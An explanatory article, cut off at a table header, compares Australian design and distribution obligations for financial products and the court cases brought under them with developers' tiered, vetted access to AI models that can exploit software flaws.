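# Product governance rules for matching AI capabilities to appropriate users

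## Product governance and tiered AI access: the background

Product governance is a branch of financial regulation that makes the firm behind a product responsible for matching it to the people who buy it. The firm must identify in advance which customers the product suits, direct sales towards them, monitor how they fare, and change or withdraw the product if the match turns out badly. Australia has the most complete set of these rules, the design and distribution obligations (DDO), which form Part 7.8A of the Corporations Act 2001 and have applied since 5 October 2021. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) enforces them.

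Some AI models are now so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their developers have begun to offer different customers different levels of access. Under tiered access, the model or safeguards a user gets depend on who they are and what they have shown about themselves. Financial regulators have worked on a similar problem of matching products to customers for well over a decade, and their court cases and reviews give some idea of which solutions work.

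### From warning the buyer to restraining the seller

Australian financial services law used to rely on disclosure, which meant telling buyers what they were getting and letting them choose. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) traces the history in *Risk and Reform in Australian Financial Services Law* (2022). The Wallis Inquiry (1997), a government review of the financial system, assumed that consumers were mostly the best judges of their own interests and made disclosure central to protecting them. Legislation in 2001 then required sellers of most financial products to provide a product disclosure statement covering the product's benefits and significant risks. Governments spent much of the next decade trying to make these documents shorter and clearer, without much success. Around 2010, the statements for superannuation (retirement savings) products ranged from 46 to 154 pages.

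The case for a different approach came from a second government review, the Financial System Inquiry (2014), chaired by David Murray. It counted more than 80,000 consumers affected by investment failures over the previous ten years, with losses above A$5 billion, or A$4 billion after compensation and recoveries. At Storm Financial, close to 2,800 people faced net losses of around A$500 million on margin loans, which are loans used to buy investments and secured against them. Some of these people were near retirement and could cover a large loss only by selling the family home. There were problems with simple products too. People were buying loan insurance that their circumstances made them ineligible to claim on, and insurers rejected 11 per cent of loan insurance claims, compared with 3 per cent for personal general insurance overall. The Inquiry attributed a significant part of the investment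 losses to poor product design and distribution but acknowledged several other causes, so the A$5 billion is not an estimate of what better rules would have saved.

Murray's panel at the Financial System Inquiry considered three remedies. Industry could regulate itself, but the panel thought self-regulation was weak wherever it conflicted with commercial pressure. Sellers of complex products could test each customer at the point of sale, as the European Union was about to require, but the panel objected that such tests are expensive and that people can manipulate them. It instead recommended requiring firms to decide which kind of customer each product is for and to sell it accordingly. Firms replied that they would struggle to judge suitability for people they had never met, and that compliance costs would mean more expensive products or fewer of them. The panel expected these costs to be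 low for firms that already had good practices.

Both houses of Parliament passed the resulting bill on 3 April 2019 (Beatty and Papdi, 2019, *Design and distribution obligations and product intervention power finally legislated*). By then the Hayne Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct by banks, insurers and pension funds, had drawn national attention to the subject, though Money Management pointed out that the reform was on the agenda before the inquiry. The Act also allowed ASIC to ban or restrict products that threaten significant harm to consumers. Firms originally had to comply from 5 April 2021, but ASIC gave them six more months because of the pandemic.

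The final law does not quite follow the recommendation. Murray's panel would have excluded regulated consumer credit because lenders already had to assess each borrower, but Parliament included credit cards and home loans. Parliament also exempted margin lending facilities, so the DDO do not cover the type of loan that ruined Storm's clients, whose case was one of the Inquiry's main examples. The ALRC observes that the DDO contain no disclosure element, and they did not replace the earlier disclosure law, which remains in force.

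Six months after the vote, ASIC and its Dutch counterpart, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), published *Disclosure* (2019), a collection of 33 case studies that set out the evidence against relying on warnings. In one, only two in five people given a simple fact sheet chose the best home insurance policy (ASIC, 2019). Laboratory research in Ireland found that people become very bad at telling good deals from poor ones once they must weigh more than two or three features, and that numeracy and education help only a little. Some disclosures did harm. For example, telling clients about an adviser's conflict of interest could make them trust the adviser more. These are selected cases, and ASIC and AFM caution that the individual findings do not generalise and still regard disclosure as necessary. But the cases undermine the assumption behind the 1997 model that a buyer with the right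 document will usually make the right choice.

Britain and the European Union had acted earlier. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, published guidance on the separate responsibilities of product providers and distributors in 2007. In *Product Intervention* (2011) it went further, admitting that fair sales processes and transparent disclosure had failed to prevent "waves of severe customer detriment". Until then the FSA had held that most retail products suit somebody, and had supervised the point of sale. The EU included product governance rules in MiFID II, its 2014 directive on investment markets. Firms that manufacture or distribute investment products must identify a target market for each one, choose a distribution strategy consistent with it, and review both periodically. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains these duties in its *Guidelines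 on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023).

### The cycle in five steps

ASIC's main guide for firms, *Product design and distribution obligations* (2020), divides the Australian duties into design, distribution, and monitoring and review. Slightly narrower categories are more useful for a comparison with AI.

1. The issuer, the firm that creates the product, defines a target market: a class of customers whose likely objectives, financial situation and needs the product would probably fit. It publishes this in a target market determination (TMD). If it can find no such class, it may not offer the product.
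2. The issuer sets distribution conditions, which limit how and through whom the product may reach customers. They must be tight enough that someone who buys under them is likely to belong to the target market.
3. The issuer and its distributors screen sales in practice. The law leaves the method to them, but they must take "reasonable steps" that make actual sales reasonably likely to be consistent with the TMD.
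4. The issuer monitors the results. It has to find out whether the product reached the intended customers, whether it delivered what the firm promised, and whether people inside the target market did badly anyway. Distributors supply part of this information, including the number of complaints.
5. The issuer reviews the TMD at set intervals, and also whenever a review trigger occurs, meaning an event or figure named in advance as a sign that the TMD may no longer be appropriate. It can then leave things as they are, change the product or the way it is sold, or stop offering it.

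The word "likely" means that the DDO require firms to manage a risk, and a firm can comply with every step while some unsuitable customers still buy the product. ASIC says explicitly that the DDO are not a suitability test of each person's circumstances at the point of sale. The duties apply to selling, so they do not cover a product that a firm had already closed to new customers when the rules began, however badly it suits the people who still hold it.

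### Issuers, distributors and their clients

An issuer might be an insurer, the trustee of a pension fund or a bank that offers a credit card. A distributor is a licensed firm, or someone acting for one, that deals in the product, hands out its disclosure documents or gives general advice about it. Separate rules cover advice tailored to one person, and the reasonable-steps duty does not apply to giving it.

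These rules protect only retail clients, so a firm can sell a wholesale client a product with no TMD. Retail clients have the full protection of financial services law, and in practice they include most ordinary people and small businesses. The law treats wholesale clients as able to do without most of that protection because of their wealth, size or expertise. According to the ALRC, the aim of drawing this line in regulations in 2001 was to exclude people "better able to assess the risks" of a transaction.

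The contract for difference (CFD) has tested these rules hardest of any product. ASIC (2023) defines it as a leveraged contract for speculating on a change in the value of something else, such as a currency, a share index or a crypto-asset. The client never owns the underlying asset and, because the contract is leveraged, puts down only a fraction of the sum at stake.

Suppose a client deposits A$1,000 and trades at 20 to 1. The position is worth A$20,000. If the index rises 2 per cent, the client gains A$400, a return of 40 per cent on the deposit. If it falls 2 per cent, the client loses A$400, and a fall of 5 per cent takes the whole A$1,000. Someone who had simply put A$1,000 into the same index would have lost A$50. Ignoring fees, the percentage gain or loss on the deposit is the percentage change in price multiplied by the leverage:

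return on deposit = leverage × change in price

At leverage L, an adverse price move of 1/L wipes out the deposit. At 5 to 1 that is a 20 per cent move, which many shares can make in a bad month or two, and at 100 to 1 it is a 1 per cent move, which can happen in an afternoon. Charges for holding a position overnight add to the loss. ASIC has since used its separate product intervention power to limit the leverage that retail clients can take.

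Most of these clients lose money. In 2023 the trading platform eToro stated on its website that 77 per cent of its retail accounts lost money on CFDs. The product is still legal and widely available. In *Design and distribution obligations* (2023), a review of CFDs and similar contracts, ASIC counted more than 60 licensed firms offering them to retail clients. These firms typically deal with the public directly, so the same company is both issuer and distributor and cannot blame another firm when the product reaches unsuitable clients.

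### How access to AI came to have tiers

AI developers have argued about who should have access to their models since well before the models could do much damage. One early approach was staged release, in which a developer publishes a weaker version first and observes how people use it before releasing stronger ones. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and publishing the full one in November.

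Staged release only delays the point at which the developer gives up control. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through a controlled interface. As Toh and Jain (2026) summarise in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer can then monitor use, limit its volume, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, and cut a user off. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer loses all these powers over each downloaded copy. Structured access makes the screening, monitoring and stopping steps of the five-step cycle technically possible for AI.

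Toh and Jain point out that the earlier proposals concern what a developer ships and through which interface, which is a separate question from which users may have which capability. For most purposes, developers could set aside the question of users and apply one set of safeguards to everybody.

Models that can find and exploit software flaws made that hard to sustain. A security team looking for a flaw to fix and a criminal looking for the same flaw to exploit will ask a model for much the same help. If the model refuses both, defenders lose a tool they badly want, and if it helps both, attackers become more productive too. The remaining option is to tell the users apart. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the leading developers converging on this approach in June 2026. OpenAI vetted security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails,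 while Anthropic kept its Mythos models for selected organisations and gave the public a more restricted related model, Fable 5. An Anthropic product manager conceded that Fable 5's blocks would stop some legitimate security work. Axios also noted that this approach is commercially attractive because it lets a company sell a dangerous capability to selected customers.

### How the roles correspond

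The parties to a financial sale have rough counterparts in AI.

| Role | In finance | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Creates the product and writes the TMD | The developer of the model |
| Distributor | Sells or promotes the product | A cloud platform that offers the model, or a security vendor that passes it on inside its own service |
| Retail client | Has full legal protection | A member of the public, who gets the model with its ordinary safeguards |
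| Wholesale client | Does without most of that protection | A vetted user, for whom the developer relaxes some safeguards |

The comparison with financial products is loose in places. A developer that serves users directly is both issuer and distributor, much like a CFD firm. A security vendor that builds a model into its own product is partly an issuer too, because it creates a new product whose capabilities and customers the developer may know little about. The arrangements that Axios described had no obvious equivalent to ASIC, since the companies themselves decided which defenders to admit.

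The bigger difference is that the DDO protect customers from the product, while limits on access to hacking-capable AI protect third parties from the customer. When a CFD goes wrong, the client who bought it loses the deposit. When a criminal gets hold of a model that can break into computers, the model may work exactly as the criminal intended, and the loss falls on a hospital or business that never dealt with the developer.

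This reverses the last row of the table. Financial law gives wholesale clients access because it presumes they can look after themselves, and their intentions don't need to be checked. An AI developer does need to check users' intentions when relaxing its safeguards. A rich, expert criminal could easily qualify as a wholesale client but should not have an unrestricted hacking model.

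## Defining who a product is for

Every later step in product governance depends on the definition of the target market. A firm with a vague definition has nothing to screen customers against and cannot tell from its sales figures whether the product is reaching the wrong people. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Design and Distribution Obligations and Product Intervention Powers) Act* (2019) added the Australian rules on this to the Corporations Act as section 994B.

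### When a firm needs a determination

A firm that must prepare a prospectus or similar document, or a product disclosure statement, must normally make a TMD as well. Section 994B also covers some products outside the main disclosure rules, including many kinds of credit, if the firm issues them to retail clients. The firm must make the TMD before anyone deals in the product with retail clients, gives them its disclosure documents or advises them on it. Missing that deadline is an offence and can also lead to a civil penalty.

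Margin loans are one of several exemptions. Others include MySuper products (the default funds for compulsory retirement savings) and most ordinary company shares. Someone can therefore put their savings into a single speculative mining company without any firm having to decide whom its shares suit. The exemption for shares does not cover companies that raise money from the public in order to invest it.

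### The two-part test

A target market determination must be in writing and free for the public to read. It must set out the target market, distribution conditions, review triggers, the maximum time between reviews, how often distributors report complaints, and what other information they must send. The review and reporting periods must be reasonable given the harm clients could suffer if a problem went unnoticed, so a dangerous product needs shorter ones.

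A TMD with all these contents can still be unlawful. Under subsection (8), "it would be reasonable to conclude" two things from an appropriate TMD:

- **Reach.** A retail client who buys under the distribution conditions is "likely" to belong to the target market.
- **Fit.** The product is likely to suit the retail clients who belong to that market, judged by their "likely objectives, financial situation and needs".

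Reach is the probability that a buyer is in the target market when the product is sold under its distribution conditions. Fit is the probability that the product suits a client who is in the target market. Section 994B requires both to be likely but sets no numerical threshold. If both probabilities are 80 per cent, and the buyers in the target market resemble the rest of it, then 64 per cent of buyers (0.8 × 0.8) are in the target market and have a product that suits them. The product may also suit some of the other buyers, but a firm could pass both tests while a sizeable minority of its customers bought a product that didn't suit them.

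The broader the target market, the harder it is to show that the product suits everyone in it. If the target market is all adults, a risky product will not suit most of them. If it is experienced speculators with money to spare, suitability is easier to show, but the firm needs tight distribution conditions to keep everyone else out. ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 274* (2020), its main guide for firms, does not let an issuer define the market too broadly and then use distribution conditions to confine sales to a narrower group. The product has to suit everyone the definition covers, including people the firm does not plan to sell to.

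ASIC expects issuers to consider consumers' objectives, financial situation and needs separately, and uses credit cards as an example. In 2016–17, 1.8 million Australians, or 43.2 per cent of those with a high-interest card, were paying interest on a balance on one. The rewards and free insurance that often came with these cards may have matched what people wanted, but interest rates that often exceeded 20 per cent did not suit the finances of those who carried a large debt for long. ASIC also wants issuers to consider consumers' future needs. For example, a reverse mortgage lets older people borrow against their home and repay later, which can relieve money problems now but leave too little for aged care.

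Even when the target market is sensible, the product must do what those clients need. ASIC describes a hypothetical retirement fund with a cash option for members who want to preserve their capital, but the fees are so high that even a minor fall in interest rates would reduce that capital. The fund has to identify this problem by testing how the option would behave, then change either the option or the target market.

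ASIC revised the guide in September 2024. The 2020 version required a target market determination (TMD) to include enough information to support the conclusion that the product was appropriate, which a firm could treat as a drafting exercise. ASIC's summary of the changes, *Attachment to RG 274* (2024), makes clear that the test is objective and that a firm does not pass it by addressing appropriateness in the TMD. A persuasive TMD therefore cannot make an unsuitable product compliant. But ASIC now only encourages issuers to explain in the TMD why the product is appropriate, rather than requiring it. Issuers must still keep records of their reasons, but outsiders may see the target market without them.

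### The European and British versions

Articles 9 and 10 of *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2017), which supplements MiFID II, set out the EU's detailed rules on target markets. Article 9 requires the manufacturer to define the target market "at a sufficiently granular level" and to identify any groups whose needs, characteristics and objectives the product does not match, known as the negative target market. Australian issuers can choose whether to state exclusions, though ASIC considers them necessary in some cases, such as when some people could never claim under an insurance policy.

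Manufacturers must also assess how clients could be harmed if markets deteriorated, a firm behind the product got into financial difficulty, the product failed commercially, or demand far exceeded expectations. They must check that the product's profitability does not depend on poor results for clients.

Article 10 requires distributors to define their own target market, even if the manufacturer has not defined one. A manufacturer often has no contact with clients and has to rely on theory and past experience, whereas the distributor knows who its clients are. A firm that both manufactures and distributes a product needs only one target market assessment.

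ESMA expects manufacturers to describe the target market under five headings:

1. the type of client: retail, professional, or eligible counterparty (in practice a large institution such as a bank);
2. knowledge and experience, for example how long the client has been active in financial markets;
3. financial situation, especially the ability to bear losses;
4. risk tolerance;
5. objectives.

Manufacturers can add headings but cannot drop or merge any of these, and ESMA warns them not to rely on numerical scores alone. The EU rules also cover more types of client than the DDO, which apply only to retail clients. A European firm must define a target market even for a product aimed at professionals, and is exempt only if it sells exclusively to eligible counterparties or if the product is a simple bond.

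ESMA and ASIC are closer in practice on the role of customer knowledge than they seem. In its guide, ASIC warns issuers not to define a target market as everyone who understands the product, because the design and distribution obligations (DDO) were meant to end the reliance on informed buyers. But ASIC has accepted trading knowledge as a criterion for contracts for difference (CFDs), alongside income, savings and others, and ESMA treats knowledge as one of five requirements.

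Financial firms objected to much of this when ESMA consulted on its guidelines. Some said that distributors' client data was not detailed enough to match such specific target markets. The Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, which advises ESMA, feared that cautious firms would shut ordinary investors out of riskier products. It proposed letting clients buy outside the target market if they asked for a product on their own initiative and at their own risk. ESMA replied that national regulators had not seen investors shut out in a 2021 review, and that it worried more about firms selling complex products to the mass market. It does allow a firm to offer a complex product only to clients who ask for it, provided that sales outside the target market remain exceptions. Firms can therefore sometimes sell to people in the negative target market, but they have to justify and report those sales.

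For CFDs, ESMA confines the target market to clients who seek high risk, and it accepts that some of these products may have no compatible market. Industry respondents called that idea unjustified and extreme, but ESMA kept it. *Risky business* (2026), ASIC's review of 52 CFD issuers, gives the idea some support. It found that 68 per cent of retail clients lost money in the year to June 2024. Such a product seems unsuitable for anyone who wants a reliable profit. An issuer has to find people who want to speculate and can afford to lose, and even that may not be enough. ASIC found one exotic CFD, since withdrawn, on which 72 per cent of retail clients had lost money, and could not tell who, if anyone, it was appropriate for. The issuer refunded more than A$1.3 million to 250 clients.

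Britain wrote the requirements of Articles 9 and 10 into its own rulebook while it was an EU member and kept them after it left. Since July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which succeeded the FSA, has also applied a consumer duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty extends the target market requirement to most retail financial products and requires firms to consider the needs of vulnerable customers in each target market. *ESMA inching closer to a consumer duty*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that the FCA's duty is binding, while ESMA's guidelines are not.

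### Bit Trade: no target market at all

Bit Trade, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken in Australia, offered customers a "margin extension" that let them trade with up to five times the value of their collateral. The extension could be in cryptocurrency or in a national currency such as US dollars. When ASIC asked about the product in March 2022, Bit Trade sent it legal advice that the product was a credit facility and not a CFD. ASIC replied that the DDO cover credit facilities. The same lawyers then advised that the DDO did not apply to credit for investment, and Bit Trade kept offering the product without a TMD. ASIC sued in September 2023.

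By then the firm had a different argument. A regulation exempts certain kinds of financial accommodation from the DDO if the customer does not take on a deferred debt, so the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bit Trade Pty Ltd* (2024) depended on what counts as a debt. Bit Trade argued that only an obligation to pay money counts, that cryptocurrency is not money, and that an obligation in foreign currency is not a debt either. It also argued that customers might never have to repay anything because they could keep a position open indefinitely.

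Justice Nicholas rejected ASIC's argument that owing cryptocurrency is a debt, but found that owing US dollars is. Under Bit Trade's terms, a customer who had received dollars and later lost eligibility for margin had to give dollars back. The obligation was conditional, but the customer could not avoid it once the condition arose, so the product was a credit facility outside the exemption. Bit Trade committed a breach each time it made the product available to a new customer without a TMD, even if that customer only ever used cryptocurrency.

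In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bit Trade Pty Ltd (No 2)*, Justice Nicholas (2024) imposed a penalty of A$8 million for a breach that lasted about 35 months. ASIC had asked for A$20 million, and Bit Trade had proposed no more than A$4 million. By August 2023, 1,163 customers had used the product. They had paid the equivalent of US$7.7 million in fees and interest and lost US$5.3 million on their trades. The penalty was about US$5.1 million, less than the fees and interest. The losses are weak evidence of what a target market determination would have prevented, because one very active customer incurred 75 per cent of them and the judge could not say how many people would have avoided losses if Bit Trade had made one.

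Bit Trade argued that its risk warnings, which told customers not to use the service unless they understood the risks, had served much the same purpose as a target market determination (TMD). Justice Nicholas gave this argument very little weight and called the warnings "no substitute for a TMD", because the firm could not tell whether customers understood the risks and because a TMD would have brought other duties, such as regular reviews.

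The result also exposed a weakness in the law, because whether a product needed a TMD depended more on its legal form, which a firm can change, than on the danger to the client. After losing the case, Bit Trade stopped offering retail clients margin in national currencies. On the court's reasoning, margin purely in cryptocurrency creates no debt and appears to remain exempt, although a customer who borrows bitcoin to trade can also lose heavily.

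### FXCM: a clear definition that was wrong

In its target market determination (TMD) of 17 October 2025 for contracts for difference (CFDs), Stratos Trading (FXCM) included investors with a medium appetite for risk. The Australian regulator ASIC (2025) considered the leverage, volatility, liquidity and pricing risks of CFDs too great for these investors, regardless of the TMD's other criteria. On 5 December it issued an interim stop order, which temporarily barred FXCM from issuing CFDs to retail clients or opening accounts for new ones. Existing clients could still change or close their positions.

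In a press release, ASIC (2026) stated that FXCM had failed to respond to its concerns before the order. ASIC's longer review, however, records that FXCM had agreed to remove medium-risk investors, but only after it updated its client onboarding in February 2026. FXCM amended the TMD within days of the order, and ASIC lifted the order on 16 December.

ASIC evidently does not let one attribute make up for another. It considers a CFD unsuitable for an investor with a medium appetite for risk, even one who is wealthy and experienced. This is a strict reading of the fit test, which the regulator reached without a court hearing. The reading also depends on the term "medium", which ASIC's announcement did not define, so two firms with different questionnaires could easily put the same person in different categories.

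### What makes a definition testable

FXCM's definition was at least clear enough for ASIC to see what was wrong with it, but many others in ASIC's CFD review were not. Some issuers wrote that an attribute "may or may not" put a client in the target market, without explaining when it would. Many left out the client's financial situation. Others used "traffic-light" templates, which rate client attributes by colour. ASIC found that these templates described typical CFD clients poorly. During the review, 39 issuers changed their target markets, some by plainly listing who was included and excluded.

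ASIC's guide calls for "objective, tangible parameters". One of its examples is a basic bank account for people who are eligible under the banking industry's code, such as holders of a government concession card, which bank staff can ask to see. A useful test of any definition is whether two employees with the same customer file would agree on whether the customer fits it. They probably would if a CFD definition required savings of at least ten times the planned deposit and excluded anyone trading with borrowed money, because they could largely check both points against bank records. They might well disagree about whether someone was "comfortable with some risk".

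Stated exclusions help because they tell staff when to stop. A client may have the right income, experience and objectives, and a definition that lists only desirable attributes leaves staff to decide how much a serious problem, such as a recent job loss, should count against them. An exclusion settles that in advance. Precision has a price, though, as the European firms pointed out. Each further attribute is something the distributor has to find out about every client, and a definition that nobody has the data to apply is no more testable than a vague one. (How well firms check the answers is a separate problem, and questionnaires have a poor record.)

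### Suitability and intent

All of these attributes are meant to protect the client. The table lists the criteria that CFD issuers added to their TMDs during ASIC's review and whether each might also help a firm judge a user's intentions. The last column is an inference, since the fit test does not cover harm to others.

| Attribute | Bearing on suitability | Bearing on intent to harm others |
|---|---|---|
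| Age, income and savings | Whether the client can bear a loss | Almost none |
| Employment status | Whether income is secure | Some, if an employer confirms a professional reason for using the product |
| Source of funds | Whether the client is risking borrowed or retirement money | Some, because it may reveal links to crime |
| Knowledge and experience | Whether the client can use the product competently | None, but skill increases the damage a malicious user could do |
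| Risk appetite | Whether the client can tolerate losses | Very little |
| Purpose and timeframe | Whether the product serves the client's goals | The most direct, but easy to lie about |
| Vulnerability | Whether the client needs extra protection | None, though someone else may be exploiting the client |

Most of the criteria that make a financial definition testable are of little use against misuse, and expertise can make a customer more dangerous. The customer's purpose is the most relevant criterion, but their own statement of it is poor evidence. An investor who exaggerates their experience to get a CFD account mainly risks their own money, whereas someone who wants to attack others has a strong reason to claim a respectable purpose and is the person the definition needs to exclude. A firm would need evidence that the customer cannot simply invent, such as a verified identity, confirmation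 from an employer or a record of past conduct.

The negative target market has the same limitation. It identifies people whose own needs the product does not meet, so a capable criminal with a clear use for it would not be included. European law comes closer to addressing the problem in Article 9(4), which requires manufacturers to consider before launch whether a product could threaten the orderly functioning or stability of financial markets. This protects people who never bought the product, but the firm assesses the product as a whole and does not have to ask which customers would cause the harm.

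## Checking customers before they get the product

Once a firm has defined its target market, it has to check whether applicants belong to it. Most firms do this by asking them. Court cases and ASIC's reviews since 2021 show that this can go wrong in many ways, few of which involve a dishonest applicant.

### The duty to take reasonable steps

Section 994E of the Corporations Act requires firms to take "reasonable steps" that will make sales consistent with the TMD, or are reasonably likely to. Subsection (1) places this duty on the issuer that made the TMD. Subsection (3) places it on every regulated firm that distributes the product, including an issuer that sells directly to the public. Justice Moshinsky (2025), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Australian Unity Funds Management Limited*, set out what makes a step reasonable. It has to be something the firm is reasonably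 able to do in the circumstances, taking into account:

- how likely sales outside the TMD are;
- what harm such sales might do, and how serious it would be;
- what the firm knows, or ought to know, about that likelihood and harm and about ways of reducing them;
- whether suitable ways of reducing them are available.

The seller of a dangerous product that attracts many unsuitable people therefore has a heavier legal duty than a bank offering a basic savings account. A firm also cannot plead ignorance of what is in its own application forms, because the rule covers what it "ought to know".

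The duty concerns what the firm does, so a firm that checks no clients is in breach even if the client is a perfect match for the product. Subsection (3) applies only once a TMD exists, so a firm that never made one breaches section 994B instead.

A questionnaire is the obvious way to check customers because a TMD describes people's objectives, finances and appetite for risk. Often only the client knows these things, and the firm usually deals with the client through a website. Each attribute in the TMD can become a question, software can score the answers in seconds, and the firm keeps a record. ASIC found that most CFD issuers used a form that asked about the client's circumstances and then gave a multiple-choice quiz on CFD trading. But the client wants the product and the firm wants the fees, so neither gains anything immediate from a failed test.

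### Australian Unity: answers nobody read

Australian Unity Funds Management ran a fund that let people invest in individual mortgage loans. From December 2022, its target market determination (TMD) described the fund's intended investors as people who wanted income, accepted high risk, would invest less than a quarter of their investable assets, and could wait a year or more to withdraw.

Online applicants answered questions about these points, but the form came pre-filled with answers that put them inside the target market, so anyone who clicked straight through would pass. A note on the form did explain this. Paper applicants got no questionnaire until 30 September 2022, and after that they could leave it blank.

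The form's design made little difference because nobody at the firm reviewed any answers between 5 October 2021 and 21 August 2023. Justice Moshinsky found 328 contraventions of section 994E(3): 89 sales without a questionnaire and 239 with one that nobody had reviewed. When the firm later had the forms examined, 144 of the 239, or 60 per cent, had at least one answer suggesting the investor was outside the target market. Any of those investors who applied online must have replaced a passing answer with a failing one. They had apparently answered candidly, and the firm sold them the product anyway. The sales to the other 95 investors, who gave no disqualifying answer, were also contraventions.

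The agreed facts did not explain how this had happened. The judge was not satisfied with them, and the firm filed an affidavit. The manager responsible for preparing the firm for the DDO had no previous experience of them and no formal training. When ASIC examined him, he said he had not thought the application forms were part of the DDO. By 11 October 2021, six days after the rules began, he knew that the team receiving the answers had not been trained in what to do with them. The compliance team noticed the problem in November 2022 and the head of the business heard of it in March 2023, but the firm did not start reviewing the old answers until August 2023. After finishing that review, it left another 17 questionnaires unread. Justice Moshinsky wrote that the need to review the questionnaires "would seem to be a matter of common sense".

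Australian Unity admitted the contraventions and agreed to a penalty of A$7.125 million. By the firm's analysis, only one account lost money overall, about A$88,800, among the 233 investors who were or might have been outside the target market, so the penalty evidently did not reflect investors' losses. Since July 2024 the online form has stopped anyone who gives a disqualifying answer from continuing.

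### eToro: a test that was hard to fail

According to ASIC, eToro did use the answers but scored them so generously that almost everyone passed. ASIC sued in August 2023, in its first court action under the DDO over CFDs. eToro is defending the case, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The last entry in ASIC's record of the case lists a hearing to continue on 27 and 28 April 2026. An earlier ruling by Justice Stellios (2025), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v eToro AUS Capital Limited*, dealt only with confidentiality. It restricted access to detailed customer data that eToro intends to use in its defence.

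ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2023), the document that opened the case, describes two versions of the screening test. Under the version used until 25 January 2022, an applicant could trade CFDs after scoring 5 of a possible 41 points. ASIC's *Amended Statement of claim* (2024) adds that having traded a single stock was worth 5 points by itself. The first version excluded 8 per cent of retail clients, and its replacement excluded 6 per cent.

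The replacement combined a "trading test" with a "risk test". An applicant failed the risk test only by giving all four of these answers:

- their purpose was future planning or saving for a home;
- they wanted the lowest of five levels of risk;
- their net annual income was below $200,000;
- their cash and liquid assets were below $200,000.

A cautious person on a modest income who had saved $200,000 towards a home would therefore pass.

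A firm can evidently ask sensible questions but make them ineffective by failing only applicants who give every bad answer. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all applicants give each of the four bad answers, and that the answers are independent. The share who give all four, and so fail, is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent. If any one were enough to fail, the share would be 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. The gap would be narrower in practice because real answers tend to go together. For example, people with low incomes often have low savings too.

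The trading test worked in the same way, and one of the bad answers needed to fail it was a failed quiz. From about December 2022, applicants taking the quiz had to mark which of five statements about CFDs were correct. They failed only if they got at least four wrong. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would pass in 26 cases out of 32, or 81 per cent of the time. Applicants could also pass by ticking all five statements, or by ticking only one, even if it was false.

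ASIC also alleges that applicants could change their answers without limit, and that prompts appeared when they chose answers that might make them fail. Those who failed the risk test could not trade CFDs with leverage until they changed their answers enough to pass.

Another problem was that, under eToro's first two TMDs, anyone who passed its own "appropriateness test" was in the target market, even if they met none of the other criteria. The test could therefore never admit someone from outside the target market.

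ASIC counted 29,965 clients who opened accounts between 5 October 2021 and 14 June 2023 and used them to trade CFDs. Of these, 9,864 had said they had no financial knowledge, 3,179 that they were mainly saving for a home, and 11,376 that they had less than $10,000 in cash and liquid assets. As at Australian Unity, the warning signs were in eToro's own records. In its amended claim, ASIC raised the count to at least 33,584 new accounts, about 22,125 of which lost roughly A$36 million in total. ASIC and eToro disagree about which clients the case covers.

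ASIC's explanation is that an ineffective test brought eToro more clients and therefore more revenue. ASIC also argues that people who passed might reasonably believe that eToro had properly assessed whether the product suited them. In that respect, a weak test could be worse than no test, because it reassures people who should have been turned away.

### Binance: documents and human reviewers

In April 2022 Oztures Trading, which traded as Binance Australia Derivatives, decided to offer cryptocurrency derivatives only to wholesale clients and "sophisticated investors". Sophisticated investors are people the law lets a firm treat like wholesale clients because of their experience. Binance therefore made no TMD, prepared no product disclosure statements and had no complaints procedure that met the standard for retail clients. Any retail client it accepted would lack these protections.

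This resembles the vetting of AI users more closely than an ordinary CFD questionnaire does. An applicant claimed a special status, supplied evidence for it, and received a riskier product if a reviewer agreed. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Oztures Trading Pty Ltd*, Justice Moshinsky (2026) described roughly the following procedure.

1. The applicant read risk warnings and acknowledged that the service was only for people who met the definition of a wholesale client.
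2. They chose one of five categories, such as high-net-worth individual or professional investor, and ticked a box to certify that they met its criteria.
3. Anyone claiming to be a sophisticated investor took a ten-question multiple-choice test with a pass mark of 80 per cent. They could retake it as often as they liked, and the questions were the same every time.
4. The applicant signed a statement that their information was true.
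5. They submitted whatever supporting documents their category required.
6. A member of the compliance team checked the documents by hand and approved or rejected the application.

About 1,100 people applied between July 2022 and April 2023, and Binance rejected more than 500 of the applications, a much higher share than eToro's 6 to 8 per cent. But 524 of the 611 clients with accounts, or 86 per cent, had not provided enough information to show that they qualified, and 437 of those 524 received at least one product.

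The 86 per cent figure may include customers who would have qualified as sophisticated investors if Binance had followed the correct procedure. Binance had accepted about 460 of the 524 as sophisticated investors. The law requires a firm to give such clients a written statement of why it is satisfied that they have the necessary experience, and Binance gave no statement to any of them. That omission alone made them all retail clients in law, however experienced they were. Binance did not determine whether they met the rest of the legal test, so the number who would have qualified is unknown. Some had a weak case because there was little or no evidence that they had traded, or because their previous employers appeared to have no connection with derivatives.

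The missing statement had a practical use, because a reviewer who has to write down why an applicant qualifies must find evidence in the file.

Justice Moshinsky found that the knowledge test did not adequately check whether applicants had the relevant experience. If each question had four options, someone guessing at random on a single attempt would have about one chance in 2,400 of getting the eight correct answers needed to pass. But the questions were the same each time and attempts were unlimited, so the same person could change one answer at a time and watch the total score. They would need at most two trials to work out each answer, and could be sure of passing within 18 attempts without learning anything about derivatives.

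#### Why the reviewers approved them

The agreed facts in this case did not explain the errors either, and the judge again asked for more. Binance filed an affidavit by Cheung Yin Pok, an Abu Dhabi-based compliance officer for the wider group, who had reviewed a sample of the files.

| Status claimed | Evidence Binance asked for | What the file contained |
|---|---|---|
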